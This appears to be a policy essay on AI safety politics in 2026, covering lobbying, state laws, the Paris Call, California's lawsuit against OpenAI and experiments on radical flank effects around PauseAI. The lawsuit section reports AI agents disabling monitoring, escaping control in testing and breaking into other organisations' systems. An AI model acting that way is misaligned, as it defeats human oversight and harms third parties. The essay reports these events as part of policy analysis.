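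Leicht complains more broadly that AI safety in Washington depends on a handful of organisations that all use similar tactics. He describes their response to the Great American AI Act, which would have turned the most ambitious state laws into federal law, made them easier to enforce and funded the government's AI testing centre. The safety groups forcefully rejected the bill because of preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not discuss the bill's safety provisions, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

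According to Leicht, the groups had made two bets. One was that public concern would keep growing and bring a better offer later. The other was on the very broad alliance they had built to defeat the ten-year ban, which included labour unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists. Most of these allies would never give up state laws on their own issues in return for rules about catastrophic risk. Leicht considers each bet reasonable, but does not want the whole field to make the same ones. He worries that politicians with new ideas will see what happened to Trahan and keep quiet. He would like AI company employees, many of whom are about to become rich, to fund a wider range of groups, including ones that disagree with each other.

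He admits he liked the draft, and later events partly support the groups he criticises. Trahan was not deterred, and seven weeks later she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which included independent audits. By September, senators were discussing a power to block models. The offers improved, but they all still included preemption, and none has become law. If Congress passes something weaker than the June draft, the groups will have been wrong to wait.

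A concentrated movement does have advantages, as Leicht acknowledges. It can put all its effort behind one strategy, and a Democrat can hardly win a majority for AI rules without unions and child safety groups. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, complained of the opposite problem, that people worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination were attacking each other while lobbyists gained the advantage. They suggested that the two groups unite behind policies such as independent audits, incident reporting, clear liability and more expertise in government. Something like that alliance has since formed. It has been very good at stopping preemption, which its members oppose, but it has not yet agreed on which laws to pass.

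### Appeals to the companies

Even the legislators who sponsored the state laws doubt that law will be fast enough. On 3 September 2026, two legislators from New York, two from Illinois and Wiener from California published Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. The statement calls on all frontier developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify.

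The legislators had sponsored what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, yet wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, though they did not mean pacing to replace legislation. This is a concession to the people who work inside the companies, since it leaves the most urgent step to them. The statement does not mention competition law, which may forbid companies from agreeing to coordinate their pace, and the legislators could not exempt companies from federal law.

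Amodei proposed common limits among developers nine days later. He had probably been working on his essay for some time, and the employees had petitioned for something similar in July, so the legislators deserve little of the credit. No framework of the kind they described had appeared by early December.

Governments have also sought promises internationally. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company could test nothing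 for years without breaking its promise, so the call adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised. If the companies do send the shared alerts, those may be useful.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman over harms to ChatGPT's users, including children. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office called this the first suit of its kind by a state. But California's suit concerns the danger that the safety field has worried about most, a developer losing control of its models.

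Bonta's complaint relies on laws much older than frontier AI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), these are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. He wants a court to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

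OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major developer had found (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also cited the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. Pusateri is right that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, but this does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people.

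According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after voluntarily disclosing only 27 to the public. If that is accurate, about two-thirds of the known incidents came to light because a state could demand answers. An embedded evaluator might also have found them, but only if the company had invited one in.

The suit could also make developers less candid. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies will notice that the safety research a company publishes can be used as evidence against it. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring all developers to disclose the same kinds of incidents, so that no company benefits from disclosing less.

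The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. In deception cases, courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, because it would be the first such court order against a frontier developer.

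### Weak laws passed and strong laws blocked

The table follows the most demanding provision in each text.

| Text | Most demanding provision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The state could sue before any harm | Legislators limited it to harm or imminent threats; Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53 | Independent audits from 2030 | Wiener removed them; the rest became law |
| RAISE Act | No release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Hochul had it removed; the rest takes effect in January 2027 |
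| EU AI Act | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits | Pending; lapses in January 2027 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government could block a model's release | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

Before the California and New York bills became law, they lost the provisions that would have let outsiders judge or stop a developer. The resulting laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, which the leading developers had already agreed to do in some form. Neither law makes developers liable for a catastrophe or requires the independent audits that Arnold and Toner recommended to both camps. The European Union is the exception, though much there depends on a code that companies can decline to sign.

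Lobbying is an obvious explanation, but SB 1047 also came before the public had seen AI agents attack anyone, and some independent experts opposed it on its merits. The state laws may also have passed because they were modest enough for Anthropic to support and for OpenAI not to fight to the end. With so few laws, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

A weak law may help or hinder a stronger one. California passed its law first, New York and Illinois followed, and the federal drafts of 2026 borrowed from these state laws and added audits or a power to block models. But each federal draft would also have stopped states from going further. If Congress adopts a modest version and forbids states from passing anything stricter, the state laws will have helped to set an upper limit on regulation.

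There is little evidence yet on whether these laws restrain anybody. Developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so having one doesn't show that the law works. Better evidence would be a company that kept a burdensome commitment because its lawyers feared a penalty, or that delayed a model because European officials objected to its risk assessment. New York's oversight office will start receiving incident reports in 2027, and officials could compare them with what the same companies tell the public. They could use California's 80 incidents against 27 as a baseline.

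## Experiments on whether radical demands help moderate ones

Campaigners who demand a halt to AI development might make it easier to pass milder rules, such as the independent audits that Wiener dropped from SB 53, because audits look modest next to a halt. They might also make audits harder to pass, if legislators decide that everyone who warns about AI is an extremist. Social scientists call it a positive radical flank effect when a movement's radical wing raises support for its moderate wing, and a negative one when it lowers that support.

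The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in 1984, arguing that radical Black organisations in the 1960s had led white donors to give more money to moderate ones. Later researchers ran experiments because historical evidence alone cannot show whether the radicals caused the increase. Radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics when a moderate rival is already winning attention.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

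A group can be radical in what it demands or in how it protests. PauseAI demands a worldwide halt but protests lawfully, while Stop AI wants a permanent ban and has blocked OpenAI's doors.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) varied a group's demands and tactics separately. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on factory farms, and others that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that its members had blocked meat producers' offices, thrown blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. The second experiment used the same design with 1,656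 people and two climate groups.

The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| Other group's tactics | Other group's demands | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Violent or destructive | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Violent or destructive | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the animal rights experiment and by 3.8 points in the climate one. Both effects are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. The tactics made the moderate group seem less radical by contrast, and participants identified with it more. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

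PauseAI combines a radical demand with peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates was slightly higher when they appeared alongside a group like that than alongside one with moderate demands and tactics, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. So the experiments give little reason to think that demanding a halt makes audits more popular, and no sign that it makes them less popular.

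The demand may reduce support for the group that makes it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals for food. PauseAI might lose less support, because a pause is already popular with the public. In an August 2023 poll, 58% of Americans supported a six-month pause. But if most people find a pause reasonable, demanding one can't do much to make audits look moderate by comparison. Any contrast would have to influence legislators and company managers, who are more likely to think a pause extreme, and neither experiment studied them.

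Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. AI safety's opponents do try to persuade people of this. Mowshowitz complained that they attached the word "pause" to people who had never asked for one.

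### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the effect in a real campaign. For a week in November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. YouGov polled the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to increase more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

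The researchers published a paper on the protest in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Writing in Big Issue, Social Change Lab's director said that awareness of the protest "made people more likely to support" Friends of the Earth. The study's design doesn't support that causal claim, because people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protest. The United Nations climate summit COP27 began the same week, and following it may have led people both to notice Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replied that, in that case, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they didn't. This is a decent answer, though the summit might have affected opinions of a well-known charity and opinions of particular policies differently.

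Even if the link is causal, it is weak. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Greater awareness would therefore account for about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. Something else, perhaps the summit, must explain the rest.

People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less likely to increase their support for climate policies, although this could be chance. This result matters more to the AI debate, because a moderate AI safety group that gained admirers in the same way would be no closer to getting its bill passed.

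### Studies that found no benefit

The largest experiment contradicts Simpson and colleagues. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax. Support for a moderate climate group did not rise, although the sample was large enough that an effect as large as the one in the American experiments should have been visible.

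Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people read about a British campus protest and 455 read about an American campaign against fracking. A radical wing increased support for the moderates in the British case, but only reduced support for the radicals in the American one.

Researchers also disagree about whether anger at protesters reduces support for their cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which it did, covering animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump. But Joly found that people disliked climate blockades and yet did not significantly change their views of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people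 in Britain, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against climate action.

The studies most consistently find that disruption makes people dislike whoever does it. Any benefit to moderates is small and appears only in some settings, so hoping to help lobbyists is a poor reason to block an office.

### Messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a call for a pause changes support for milder AI rules, or how people react to AI protests. Social Change Lab said in a request for research funding, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was "virtually no empirical research" on mobilising people around AI governance. The existing experiments mostly compare warnings about different harms.

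In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

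This method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade. Social Change Lab's own experiment, from March 2026, is better because it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. Job losses, which had won the American ranking, scored only 58, so the two studies support different messages for campaigners to use instead of extinction.

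Extinction warnings seem to change beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to some of their 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about nearer harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against one version of the negative flank effect, in which people who warn about extinction draw attention away from those who warn about discrimination.

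An experiment by Brodeur comes closer to measuring political effects. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. But voters who want to limit data centres' electricity use may not want to limit AI training, and a law written for them could leave the risk of losing control of AI unchanged.

Campaigners also do not always need to persuade the general public. ControlAI, a British group with a small team, used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred members of parliament to back AI safety measures. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) says that other organisations already spend heavily on mass communication, and that his group focuses on organising people who are already worried rather than winning over the unconcerned. Most people's preference for messages about jobs matters less for organising those who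 are already worried.

### What PauseAI and Stop AI have done

PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, when a handful of people gathered outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it organised protests in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul. Its largest march, through London on 28 February 2026, drew around 300 people and passed the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes, and each supplied about half the marchers. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition asked for binding citizens' assemblies on AI as well as a global pause on frontier research.

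Miller counts about 20 volunteers who do more than three hours of organising a month, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up. He hopes that an AI disaster will bring a million people to a march in Westminster. A reader put the chance of that scenario at about 0.5%. Miller thought this figure was misleadingly low because a government would be much more likely to act after a disaster.

Police arrested some members of Stop AI for blocking OpenAI's doors, and in November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Sam Altman with a subpoena for their trial while he was on stage at a public event. One of the group's leaders said that a co-founder punched him late that year in an argument about the organisation. Stop AI expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. The group feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San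 Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

The following July, OpenAI endorsed its employees' petition for tools to pace AI, so the episode evidently did not make the subject untouchable. This suggests that a radical wing cannot easily discredit a whole movement, though the episode may have put off some people who would otherwise have signed.

### Whether the protests moved the companies

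PauseAI spent three years demanding a halt, and in 2026 the leading developers began to talk about slowing down. Three things make it doubtful that this was a positive flank effect.

Radical demands can make moderate ones look reasonable by contrast only to people who have noticed the radicals. After Just Stop Oil's motorway protests, 92% of British adults said they had heard of the group. PauseAI's biggest march drew a few hundred people. AI company staff probably know of PauseAI, since activists protest outside their offices, but we can only guess whether the group changed what they thought reasonable.

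Faster AI progress could also have caused both the protests and the companies' change of language, without the protests influencing the companies. Miller expects that "AI progress itself will be the primary driver of our growth", and the same acceleration was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down.

The employees' use of "pacing" instead of "pause" doesn't settle the question either, because both the positive and negative flank effects predict it. "Pacing" may have sounded sensible because PauseAI had made a halt the extreme option, or campaigners may have discredited "pause" so badly that employees needed another word before they could ask for anything. To test which effect occurs, researchers could show some company staff or legislative aides a report of a PauseAI march, others a report of a Stop AI blockade and others nothing, then ask all of them about mandatory audits.

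PauseAI more plausibly influenced a smaller decision by Google DeepMind. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google DeepMind had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have intended to do so anyway, but the change closely matched the complaint. PauseAI was asking the company only to keep a promise it had already made, not to halt development, so its most plausible success came from a moderate demand.
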